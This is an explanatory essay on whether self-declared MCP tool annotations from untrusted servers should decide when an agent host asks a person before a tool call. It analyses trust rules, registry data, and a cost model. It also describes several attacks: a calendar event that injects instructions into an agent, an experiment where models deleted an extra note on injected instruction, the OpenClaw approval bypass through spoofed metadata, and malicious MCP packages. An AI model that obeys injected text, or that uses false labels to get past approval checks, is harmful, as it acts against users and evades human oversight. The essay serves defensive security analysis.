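# Whether self-declared tool metadata from untrusted servers can carry safety weight

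## What do tool servers declare about their tools, and who acts on it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or delete a file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and call such tools, including tools that strangers wrote and that run on strangers' machines. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP release calendar lists a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next one.

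Since a March 2025 revision of the protocol, the author of an MCP server has been able to attach up to four true-or-false labels to each tool. The labels state whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy things, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. An application can use them to decide when to stop and ask a person. But whoever writes the labels also controls the tool, and the application often knows nothing about that author. People therefore disagree about how much protection should depend on the labels.

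### From the tool list to the tool call

The host is the application the user works in; Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation gives Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples. A server is a program on the user's computer, or a remote service, that offers tools and describes them to the host. The host contains one connector, called a client, for each server, so a rule for clients is in effect a rule for hosts. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, coordinates the model, and enforces security policy and consent. The server receives only the information it needs.

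Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The host has already sent each connected server a `tools/list` request, and each server has returned its definitions. The definition of a file-deleting tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Delete a file from the project folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
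    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The host passes each tool's name, description and input schema to the model, which needs them to pick a tool and fill in its arguments. In the message flow of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model's selection goes back to the client, not the server. A proposal to run `delete_file` on a certain path has not yet changed any file, and the host can forward it, show the user a dialog with the path in it, or refuse. To forward it, the host sends a `tools/call` request. The server then runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's input.

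The four labels appear only in the listing. A `tools/call` request carries the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs whatever code its author has put behind that name. No step in the exchange compares the code with the labels. A server may also change its set of tools after the user first looks at the listing. It should notify hosts that have subscribed to such changes, but they depend on that same server to send the notice.

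The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents differ on how often a host should ask the user for permission. The general principles in the specification's overview require a host to obtain the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool. The page on tools is looser, advising that a person should always be able to deny a call and that hosts should ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations". The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce any of this at the protocol level. If hosts asked before every call, the labels would not affect whether they asked. The labels matter because a host designed to interrupt people less often needs some way to tell a sensitive call from a harmless one.

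### Four hints and their pessimistic defaults

The labels are formally called tool annotations. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour, and these are all optional and have "hint" in their names. Another, `title`, is only a display name. The table sorts every value by whether it is a reason for the host to take more care or less. The definitions come from the Model Context Protocol schema, which formally describes the protocol's messages. The host actions come from a post on the protocol's blog in which the maintainers explain what annotations can and cannot do.

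| Hint | Value that adds caution (the default) | Value that waives caution | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false: the tool may modify its environment | true: it does not | On true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | true: the tool may make destructive updates | false: it only adds | On true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | false: a repeated call may have a further effect | true: repeating it with the same arguments changes nothing more | On true, retry after a failure |
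| `openWorldHint` | true: the tool may deal with outside entities | false: it works in a closed domain | On true, check the output for untrusted content |

In every row, the default is the cautious value, so a tool without hints counts as able to write, to destroy and to reach outside systems, and as unsafe to repeat. If a host follows these pessimistic defaults strictly, a hint can change its assumptions only by making them less cautious. In the `delete_file` example, the first two values repeat the defaults and the last two are less cautious. However, not all hosts follow the defaults strictly, and the maintainers report that many servers ship without any hints.

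Under the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, which is reasonable because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything. But an author who sets `readOnlyHint` to true, whether by mistake or on purpose, also switches off the warning about destruction. A host that follows the schema literally would ignore `destructiveHint: true` on such a tool, even though the contradiction is a reason for suspicion.

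A true hint can also guarantee less than its name suggests. A tool that fetches every message in a mailbox counts as read-only, because the term concerns modification, not secrecy. A tool with `destructiveHint` set to false may still write, as long as it only adds. The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs. The schema's examples are clear (a web search tool is open, a memory tool is closed), but the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that "external" could mean outside a company's network or outside a single machine. They treat this hint as different in kind from the other three, which mostly help a host decide whether to ask before a call. `openWorldHint` matters just as much after the call, because what an outside system sends back can be dangerous too.

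### Which servers count as trusted

The official Model Context Protocol page on tools states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." This rule predates the July 2026 revision, since the previous revision has the same sentence. The protocol's schema is blunter: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." Programmers who build hosts are likely to see the schema's version, because it also appears in the reference pages of the protocol's official libraries, *v2026_07_28* for Python and *ToolAnnotationsSchema* for TypeScript.

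These are different rules. The sentence on the tools page tells a host what attitude to take and leaves open what to do about it. A host could regard a hint as untrusted and still show an extra warning when an unknown server labels its own tool destructive, on the reasoning that a needless warning costs little. Read literally, the schema's sentence forbids even that, since showing a warning because of the hint is arguably a decision based on it. Yet the blunter sentence has the weaker formal standing. By the convention in the specification's Model Context Protocol overview, words such as "must" and "should" have their defined force only in capitals. The "MUST" on the tools page is in capitals and the schema's "should never" is not. (Nor is the overview's demand for consent before every tool call.)

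Both rules depend on whether a server is trusted, but the specification does not define "trusted server". A server can send its name and version with each response, but under the Model Context Protocol schema that information is self-reported, the protocol does not verify it, and hosts should not rely on it for security decisions. A host therefore has to judge trust from something outside the protocol's messages, such as who runs the server or how the user came to install it.

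The Model Context Protocol maintainers left this gap deliberately. When reviewers of the original proposal asked what use a hint is to a client that cannot trust it, the maintainers settled on a compromise in which hints are untrusted by default and each client decides how much weight to give them, based on what it knows about the server. As an example, they contrast a company that runs its own servers behind a login with a person who installs an unknown server from the internet. They write that hints from the company's servers can drive policy, while hints from the unknown server are "informational at best".

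According to the same post, most clients do not make that distinction in practice and treat a server as trusted once it is installed. This largely defeats the rule, because a host that trusts every installed server can comply with the "MUST" and still let every hint it receives affect what it does.

### Two dangers, and what safety weight measures

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. It works because language models follow instructions they find in content and, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers put it, cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

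The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The event's description contained the attacker's instructions, the calendar tool delivered them to the model, and the model could carry them out with the code-running tool. The attack did not require false metadata on either tool. Truthful hints are of some use against it, because a host can ask the user for confirmation before running a tool marked as destructive, whatever the model has just read. However, the hints don't make the model more resistant to malicious instructions, and a truthful `readOnlyHint: true` on the calendar tool would have given no sign that the tool could deliver them.

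A tool that misdescribes itself is a separate danger, which can arise even when the user's request is innocent, the model chooses sensibly, and no attacker has planted text anywhere. For example, a server's author can label a tool read-only but write code that deletes files. The host reads the label and skips the dialog, and the tool deletes the files. The hint offers no protection here, because the author uses it to get past the check. Willison also passes on a warning about "rug pulls", in which a tool that looked safe when the user approved it later changes its definition and sends the user's access keys to an attacker.

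One server can pose both dangers. The model reads a tool's description, so a hostile author can attack the model directly by planting instructions there. A true-or-false hint can't contain instructions, so an inaccurate one does harm mainly by changing what the host does to protect the user.

A hint's safety weight is the degree to which it changes a protective decision, such as whether the host asks a person before a call. A tester can measure it for a particular host by changing only the hint, with the same tool, arguments and session, and checking whether the host behaves differently. Hints have no safety weight if the host only uses them to sort tools in a menu, but if `readOnlyHint: true` is enough for the host to skip the dialog, that hint alone determines whether a person is asked. Many arrangements fall in between. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe policy engines, programs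 that apply an organisation's rules to each call, in which a hint is one input among several. One of their sample rules blocks open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data.

A host may give a hint more or less weight than it deserves, and may weigh its two values differently. For example, it might show a warning for `destructiveHint: true` but ignore `destructiveHint: false`. The weight a host gives a hint limits the harm an inaccurate hint can do. A host that ignores a hint avoids that harm, but it also can't use accurate hints to show the user fewer dialogs.

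## Why might a hint written by the server's own author be worthless?

The case against giving hints any safety weight consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. The server's author writes the hint.
2. Nothing in the protocol ties the hint to the tool's code.
3. A false hint costs nothing to send.
4. The hint matters most where the host knows least about the server.
5. Therefore a protective decision, such as whether to ask a person before a call, should not depend on the hint.

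The first premise describes how MCP works. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed security extension to the protocol, notes that a typical host offers the model every tool the server lists. Admitting a server therefore means admitting all its listed tools, including any it adds later.

The second premise holds even though connections to remote servers have security features. An encrypted connection only proves that the host has reached the address it was given, and a login only settles what the user may do on that server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* notes that neither establishes whether the host should accept the server as a supplier of tools, and that a malicious site can hold a valid certificate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool's definition, code or behaviour has stayed the same since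 the user approved it. Even if a tool never changes, its hint may have been false from the start. The premise is only about the protocol, however. Someone who has a server's source code can compare it with the hints, though the user of a remote server usually has no code to read.

A server's author can type `true` as easily as `false`, and MCP has no penalty for choosing the wrong one. A lie may damage an established author's reputation if anyone notices, but an author who publishes under a new name has little to lose.

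The maintainers' contrast between a company's own servers and a stranger's illustrates the fourth premise. The company can read its servers' code and write a rule for each tool, so a hint saves it some work at most. A user of a stranger's server has little else to go on, so `readOnlyHint: true` would matter most there, but the host also has the least reason to believe it.

If the first three premises hold, a hostile author can pick whichever value brings a tool the least scrutiny. A tool that deletes files and a tool that lists them can then carry identical hints, and a host that decides by the hint alone has to ask the user about both or neither. The fourth premise is meant to rule out using hints only where lying is unlikely, on the grounds that the host could do without them there anyway.

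"Worthless" overstates the conclusion. If most authors are honest, most hints may well be true, and a host could learn something from them on average. The argument shows only that a protection is weak if the person it is meant to stop can switch it off. It also treats both values of a hint alike, although a hostile author gains mainly from the one that leads the host to skip precautions.

### Which premise each reply attacks

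Defenders of hints have several replies, and they dispute different steps of the argument.

| Reply | Step in dispute | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many servers are honest | Premise 4 | Even on a familiar server, the host has to tell harmless tools from dangerous ones |
| Believe only hints that add caution | The conclusion | All four premises may be true, but a false warning costs little more than a needless dialog |
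| Registry vetting | Premises 3 and 4 | A registry can remove a server that lies, and its review makes the server less of a stranger |
| Signatures | Premise 3 | A publisher who signs a false hint can't easily deny it later |
| Checks against real behaviour | Premise 2 | A tester can compare the hint with what the tool does |
| Confinement | Premise 2 | Technical limits can stop a tool from doing what its hint denies |
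| Labels from someone else | Premise 1 | The host's developer, an administrator or an outside reviewer writes the label |

A publisher can sign a tool's code and its hints together, but the signature ties the hints only to a publisher and a version, not to the tool's behaviour, so signatures do not belong under the second premise. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which examines signed releases of MCP servers, explains that a signature authenticates where the software came from but does not guarantee anything about what the code does with the data it receives. If a release contains a hidden harmful routine, the signature covers that routine too.

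### A real case: OpenClaw

Programmers do make the mistake that the argument warns against. In February 2026, the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, published an advisory about a flaw in the component that decides whether to ask the user before a tool call. According to *CVE-2026-32898 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the component approved some calls automatically, relying on untrusted metadata that came with the call and on loose rules about tool names. An attacker who controlled that information could make a call look like a harmless read, and the user would not be asked to approve it.

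The metadata was a category label from the Agent Client Protocol, a standard separate from MCP that connects an agent to the program its user works in. The agent runs the tools and reports each call, with its category, to the user's program. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* describes the category as a way to help choose icons and display progress, so OpenClaw had given safety weight to a display aid. The case is still closely parallel to MCP, because in both a program decides whether to ask the user based on a description that comes from outside it.

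The developers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-7JX5-9FJG-HP4M* (2026) reproduces, also describes the fix. OpenClaw no longer treats the incoming category as authorisation. It approves a call automatically only if it recognises the tool as one of its own trusted core tools, and it limits automatic reads to the working directory. The fix kept automatic approval but based it on information that OpenClaw's own developers control, much like the last reply in the table.

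This flaw may never have hurt anyone. It is rated medium severity, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of March 2026, according to GCVE (2026). But a month after the first advisory, the developers published another about the same permission system. The system had also relied on conflicting outside information about a tool's identity and could suppress the prompt for dangerous tools. GitLab's *GHSA-74wf-h43j-vvmj* (2026) rates this second flaw as high severity and lists every version before 2026.3.22 as affected, so the first fix had not removed it.

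VulnCheck, the security company that registered the first flaw, classed it as CWE-807, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", while the developers' advisory put it under two other classes of faulty authorisation. MITRE's *CWE-807*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a protection mechanism that relies on an input which an untrusted party can modify to bypass the protection. The entry dates from 2010, and most of its examples are about websites. In one, a site reads a visitor's role from a cookie, a small piece of data stored on the visitor's computer, which the visitor can edit. An MCP host that skips a dialog because an unknown server sent `readOnlyHint: true` fits the definition just as well.

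MITRE recommends encryption and integrity checks for data that has to stay with the visitor. These work because the site wrote the original value and only needs to know whether anyone has altered it. They cannot establish that a hint is true, because the untrusted party wrote the original and a false hint can reach the host unaltered. The entry also advises changing the design so that the decision does not rely on submitted inputs, which is roughly what OpenClaw did.

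### The question in the original review

MCP's designers discussed the problem before adding the hints to the protocol. The hints came from proposal 185, which Model Context Protocol lists among the changes of March 2025. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026).

During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked how a client could use the flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. Hosmer thought this rule mattered most for annotations that describe how a tool operates.

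The specification did not go that far. The maintainers' compromise let each client decide how much weight to give a hint, but it did not answer Spahr-Summers's question of how a client could decide. The April 2026 charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations still lists how annotations should interact with trust and security as an open question. The changelog of Model Context Protocol (2026) for the July revision lists no change to the hints.

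In their later blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers offer a partial answer by suggesting questions to ask about any new annotation, including whether it needs trust to be useful. They think a title does not, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. They say that `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server "isn't actionable", since skipping a confirmation only makes sense if the host believes the hint. Hosmer's stricter view of titles has some merit, however, because a misleading title shown in an approval dialog can deceive the person who has to decide. The Agent Client Protocol documentation recommends presenting a call's title as text that the agent wrote, which at least lets the user know whose claim it is.

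The maintainers also ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. They argue that if its value depends on its being true, it should be a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. The existing `readOnlyHint` has trouble with this test, because a host that skips a dialog because of the hint is relying on it being true. Yet the maintainers give skipping the dialog as their example of how to use the hint. They limit that use to trusted servers, but then it is less clear what the hint adds.

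### Useless from strangers, redundant from friends?

The objection is that the hint is worthless whether or not the host trusts the server. A host that doesn't trust the server can't believe the hint, and one that does will let the server's tools run even without the hint.

The first half of the argument is hard to fault for hints that would relax a host's precautions, as long as the host has no other evidence. It doesn't extend to warnings, since a host could heed one even from a stranger. The second half fails because it uses "trust" in two senses. A host may trust an author to describe tools truthfully but still be unwilling to run all of them without approval.

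Suppose a company runs its own file server with the tools `list_files`, `archive_project` and `delete_file`. The host has good reason to rely on what the company's developers say about them. The user still wants a dialog before a tool deletes files, because the model may misread a request or follow an instruction planted in a document. To show the dialog at the right time, the host has to identify which tools delete files. It can't determine from the developers' honesty alone whether `archive_project` only copies the files or also deletes the originals, but it can from a truthful `destructiveHint`. The tool's description might explain this too, but a program can act on a true-or-false value more easily than on prose.

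The example also weakens the fourth premise of the original argument. Even when a server's author is familiar, a host may need the hints to tell that server's tools apart, so hints may matter as much on familiar servers as on unknown ones.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation on a larger scale in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They assumed an honest server, an honest host, and a model that may call a destructive tool the user did not intend. Of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits whose code they examined, 32 have no approval step by default. Only Codex CLI had a fixed rule that uses `destructiveHint`, although VS Code skips its dialog for tools marked read-only. The researchers then paired 269 destructive tools from servers in the official MCP registry with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, after weighting, the call would run without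 enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every host asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive.

Most of that drop comes from asking the user about tools that have no hints, so the hints themselves contribute little to it. A host that asked about every call would leave no destructive call unapproved. The hints let the host skip some dialogs, though fairly few in this sample. For tools that the researchers' automatic filter flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the rule would still ask the user in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%, and would skip the dialog in about 17%. The hints would probably save more dialogs in ordinary use, because the filter left out most tools that plainly only read.

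The last 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe, even though the study assumes honest servers. Some of these hints may be correct under the protocol's definitions. For example, Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but a server's author could reasonably consider it an addition. Other hints are presumably mistakes, and a host that skips the dialog because of one exposes the user to the same deletion as if the author had lied.

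## Does it matter whether the author is careless or hostile?

The difference between a careless author and a hostile one matters when a host decides in advance how much weight to give hints, because mistakes and lies tend to appear on different tools and need different remedies. A user who loses files to a mislabelled tool suffers the same loss either way.

A careless author means no harm but labels a tool wrongly or not at all. The author may copy the hints from a template, misread the definition of `destructiveHint`, or add a delete option to an old tool and forget to update its label. These mistakes have little to do with how much damage a tool could do, so a weather tool should be about as likely to have one as a payment tool. They also don't change when a host changes its rules, because the author isn't trying to get around the rules.

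A hostile author mislabels tools to do harm. They will focus on tools that can reach something valuable and use whichever labels the host currently accepts.

### What careless labelling looks like

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints on 98,291 tools. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool. They didn't call any of the tools, so their census shows what tool authors declare but not how often those declarations are correct.

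A single combination of the four hints (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools in the census. Most of those tools come from one publisher, whose 1,274 servers supply 45.0% of the census and whose tools all have all four hints. Without that publisher's tools, that combination's share falls to 7.3%, and the most common pattern is no hints at all, at 47.2%. Each hint can be true, false or missing, and 66 of the 81 possible combinations occur, but given this concentration, that variety is weak evidence that authors think about each tool.

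The presence of a hint is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose it for that tool. The publisher's template may well be accurate, if its tools all look things up, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what tool authors intended. But one wrong value in the template would put a wrong hint on thousands of tools, although one correction would also fix them all.

Authors rarely declare that a tool is destructive. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools that also claim to be read-only, where the hint has no meaning. Only 3.1% of tools declare a destructive operation. Most tools in the registry may be harmless, but Yao and colleagues read source code and found signs of under-reporting. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools on registry servers have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, with a wide 95% interval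 of 43% to 88%. Under the pessimistic defaults, leaving the hints out mostly leads to extra dialogs.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested servers that run on the user's own machine, using 400 packages drawn at random from npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. Of these, 195 started and completed the opening exchange with the test program. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. None labelled only some, although Afsar cautions that a sample of this size can't rule out a rate of up to about 1.5%. Server authors apparently decide once per server whether to use hints. Of the 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of servers that Afsar had tested the same way. Studies of well-known servers therefore probably make labelling look more common than it is.

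The same authors made no fatal errors in their tools' input schemas, the part of a definition that specifies which arguments the model should supply. A likely reason is that a malformed schema breaks the tool and somebody notices, while a missing or wrong hint breaks nothing.

Tooling can supply some of that missing feedback. A linter, a program that checks source code for known kinds of mistake, can reject a tool that has no hints or is marked both read-only and destructive. Templates can set cautious defaults, and a reviewer can compare the labels with the code. Postmark, which sends email for other businesses' software, put hints on all 24 tools of its official MCP server and added automated tests, some of which check the hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) similarly advises developers to keep a tool's description faithful to its code. The host doesn't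 have to outwit careless authors for these measures to work, because they would rather have the label right.

### When a mistake lands on a dangerous tool

Careless errors may be somewhat more likely where they do more harm. Akav Labs' *The MCP Security Crisis* describes a server whose author had labelled every write operation correctly except the one that creates executable code, which had `destructiveHint: false`. Akav Labs sells a product that polices tool calls and names no servers, so the case is only an illustration. The label may even be correct, because the protocol's schema allows the value false for a tool that only adds data, though Akav Labs thinks any tool that creates data should count as destructive. Still, it's plausible that a template or habit that suits ordinary tools produces the wrong label for an unusual one, and that the unusual one is sometimes the most dangerous.

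An attacker can also exploit an honest author's mistake through prompt injection, without compromising the server. Yao and colleagues tested prompt injection on four agent developer kits that have no approval step by default. The user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the returned list included an injected instruction to delete another. Four of the five inexpensive models deleted the extra note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did.

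A false `readOnlyHint: true` would put a user in the same position on a host that skips dialogs for read-only tools. A careless author may mislabel any tool, but an attacker can look for the mislabelled tools that are worth abusing. A careless label on a powerful tool is therefore more dangerous than the frequency of such mistakes suggests. Correcting the label still removes the problem, unless the author is the attacker.

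### A malicious server that didn't need false hints

The best-known hostile MCP server is postmark-mcp, an npm package that imitated Postmark's server. Postmark said it had no connection to the package and had not then published its server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the package's author copied Postmark's public code and released 15 harmless versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025.

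Koi describes a package that had become part of developers' daily work, with 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, and from that estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to 15 September, only two days before the malicious one, which makes the long build-up of trust doubtful and suggests that a run of clean versions can be very short.

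Hints would not have exposed the attack. In the copy of the malicious code that Snyk published, none of the four tools has any hints, so a host that follows the pessimistic defaults would have asked the user before each `sendEmail` call. But the dialog could have shown only the arguments the model supplied, such as the recipient, subject and text. The tool added the hidden recipient after approval, and its reply listed only the intended one, so even a user who read every dialog carefully would have approved every stolen email.

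Truthful hints would not have helped either. An email tool isn't read-only, it reaches the outside world, and repeating a call sends a second message, whether or not the tool also sends a hidden copy. *Postmark MCP Server*, the documentation from Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, lists the genuine `sendEmail` under sending and not among the destructive tools. The fake could have carried the same labels, arguably without any of them being false, because none of the four hints covers who else receives the user's data.

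More recent attackers have not needed a tool call. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that posed as helpers for traders on cryptocurrency exchanges. When the security company Apiiro ran one on an isolated Windows machine, it launched malware before the agent's first tool call. Part of the malware replaces copied payment addresses with the attackers' own. Those addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November 2026, though that figure doesn't measure victims' losses. As one would expect of hostile authors, the attackers targeted people whose money was within reach.

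Hostile authors are not rare. The security company Island found more than 800 malicious code repositories disguised as MCP servers or as "skills", which are add-on instructions for agents, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. The repositories appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues.

These cases suggest that false hints may not be the main danger from hostile authors. An author whose program runs on the user's machine can usually do harm without waiting for the model to call a tool, so a false hint adds little. It adds more when the server is remote, because the author then depends on the host to send calls and any data or account access they carry. The approval dialog that a false hint removes is one of the few barriers to those calls.

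### When someone takes over an honest server

An honest publisher can also lose control of a server, as happened in November 2025 to Postman, a developer tools company unrelated to Postmark. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* traces the takeover to an automated build that installed another project's software, which was infected with a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The build gave the worm access to a token for publishing Postman's packages. Within fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 packages.

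OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that Postman's own MCP server contained a worm. The worm steals credentials, publishes them on GitHub, and may delete the user's home directory. The hints on the server's tools could have stayed accurate, because the theft was not one of the tools they described.

A host might have had good reasons to believe Postman's hints the day before. But an attacker who takes over a trusted server inherits whatever weight hosts give its hints, and can label a new tool read-only under the old publisher's name. Staying on a reviewed version reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers fixed to one version silently pulled in new dependencies, the outside packages a program needs to run.

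### When is it worth skipping the dialog?

A host that skips the dialog for tools declared read-only spares the user many small interruptions but occasionally allows harm. Let p be the chance that such a tool does harm when the model calls it, including harm from a tool that changes nothing but leaks data. Let H be the average harm when that happens, and c the burden of a dialog on the user, which includes time and some of the attention left for the next dialog. If a dialog would have prevented the harm, skipping it avoids c on every call but adds an average harm of p × H, so the host should skip it only if p × H is less than c.

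Since p can't be more than 1, a tool whose worst possible harm is smaller than c never justifies a dialog, whatever its hints. Hints matter only when a harmful call would be worse than asking, and the greater the harm, the smaller the chance of error the host can accept.

In an example with invented numbers, a host calls 1,000 tools once each, all declared read-only, and a dialog costs 10 cents. Every author means well, but ten of the tools modify something and do 4 dollars of damage each. Then p is 1% and p × H is 4 cents, so the host should skip the dialogs, accepting 40 dollars of damage to save 100 dollars of interruptions.

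Now hostile authors learn about the rule and add their own tools. Each is labelled read-only but moves $2,000 out of the user's account.

| Tools declared read-only | p | Average H (dollars) | p × H (dollars) | Total harm if the host skips (dollars) | Total cost if it asks (dollars) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 10 careless errors | 1.0% | 4 | 0.04 | 40 | 100.00 | Skip |
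| The same plus 1 hostile tool | 1.1% | 185 | 2.04 | 2,040 | 100.10 | Ask |
| The same plus 5 hostile tools | 1.5% | 669 | 9.99 | 10,040 | 100.50 | Ask |

Adding five hostile tools lowers the share of harmless tools only from 99% to 98.5%, a change that might hardly show up in a survey of accuracy. But the expected harm per call rises about 250 times, because hostile tools do far more harm than careless errors. Even one hostile tool makes skipping the worse choice unless there are more than about 33,000 other tools. Better linting would barely help, since correcting all ten careless errors would reduce the total harm only from $10,040 to $10,000.

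Published error rates are therefore a poor estimate of p. In Yao and colleagues' study, the 5.4% of tool-and-host pairs left unapproved rises to at least 10.6% across all the hosts once they include destructive tools that their filter had missed. But both figures cover only destructive tools, whereas the rule requires the share of harmful tools among those declared read-only. Also, very few hosts in that study used hints to decide whether to ask for approval, so a hostile author has had fairly little to gain from a false hint. Hints would probably become less accurate if many more hosts acted on them.

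The host could go back to asking about everything. A hostile author would then gain nothing from a false hint, and some hostile authors might leave, which would make skipping the questions attractive again. Whether the host and hostile authors would ever settle into stable behavior is a question for game theory. A less burdensome option is to apply the rule separately to groups of servers with different authors.

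Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 tools come from the user's own company, and the other 100 and the five hostile tools come from strangers. If the ten careless errors are spread evenly, nine are on the company's tools. Skipping dialogs for the company's tools costs 36 dollars in damage, and asking about the strangers' tools costs 10.50 dollars. The total is 46.50 dollars, compared with 100.50 dollars for asking about every tool. But this saving of 54 dollars depends on the company keeping control of its servers. If an attacker takes over one of its tools and steals 2,000 dollars, and this happens more than about once in 37 such rounds of calls, the saving is gone.

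These figures all assume that a dialog stops every harmful call. If users stop only a fraction q of them, a dialog prevents only q × p × H, and asking is worthwhile only if that exceeds c. For postmark-mcp, q would have been close to zero, because the dialog would have shown nothing suspicious. By the formula, the dialog would then not be worth showing, even though the tool was stealing every email, and the user would need some other protection.

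## When can a claim that nobody can check be informative?

A tool's author can claim that the tool only reads data without being able to prove it. Whether a host learns anything from that claim depends largely on what the author wants the host to do. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by modeling experts who advise clients and sellers who describe their goods. Their models don't cover software tools, so every application of their results to hints here is an inference.

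### Cheap talk and shared interests

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. A `readOnlyHint` from an unknown server meets both conditions. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. For example, a financial adviser knows how good an investment is, and a client decides how much of it to buy. Both want the client to buy more of a better investment, but the adviser always wants the client to buy somewhat more than is best for the client.

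Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser won't reveal the exact quality. Instead, the adviser divides the possible qualities into ranges and in effect reports only which range applies. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the formulas for a simple version. Quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the client wants the purchase to match it, and the adviser wants the purchase to be higher by a fixed bias b. If b is 0.1, the adviser can credibly say only whether quality is below or above 0.3. The client then buys 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of those ranges. An adviser who sees a quality of exactly 0.3 would like a purchase of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so is indifferent between the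 two messages. The adviser prefers to say "below" when quality is lower than 0.3 and "above" when it is higher, so there is no reason to lie. If b is 0.05, three ranges are possible. Once b reaches 0.25, the client learns nothing.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if sender and receiver want the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, both do exactly as well as if the sender's messages were unrelated to the facts. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two general rules that economists tend to assume: that talk is never credible because lying carries no direct penalty, and that talk generally leads to efficient results.

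Cheap talk can be informative in practice. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2021) reports a field experiment in an online labour market. Employers stated at no cost what type of worker they wanted, and job-seekers saw only some employers' statements. Job-seekers who saw them applied to more suitable employers and adjusted their wage bids, and matches improved. An employer who exaggerates probably attracts expensive applicants it doesn't want, which would make honesty worthwhile even without a penalty for lying. Falsely labelling a tool read-only doesn't create a similar problem for its author.

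Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. There is always another stable outcome in which receivers ignore all messages, so senders don't bother to make them meaningful. MCP may be partly in that state, since few hosts act on hints and many authors leave them out, though inattention would produce the same pattern.

### A game with two types of tool

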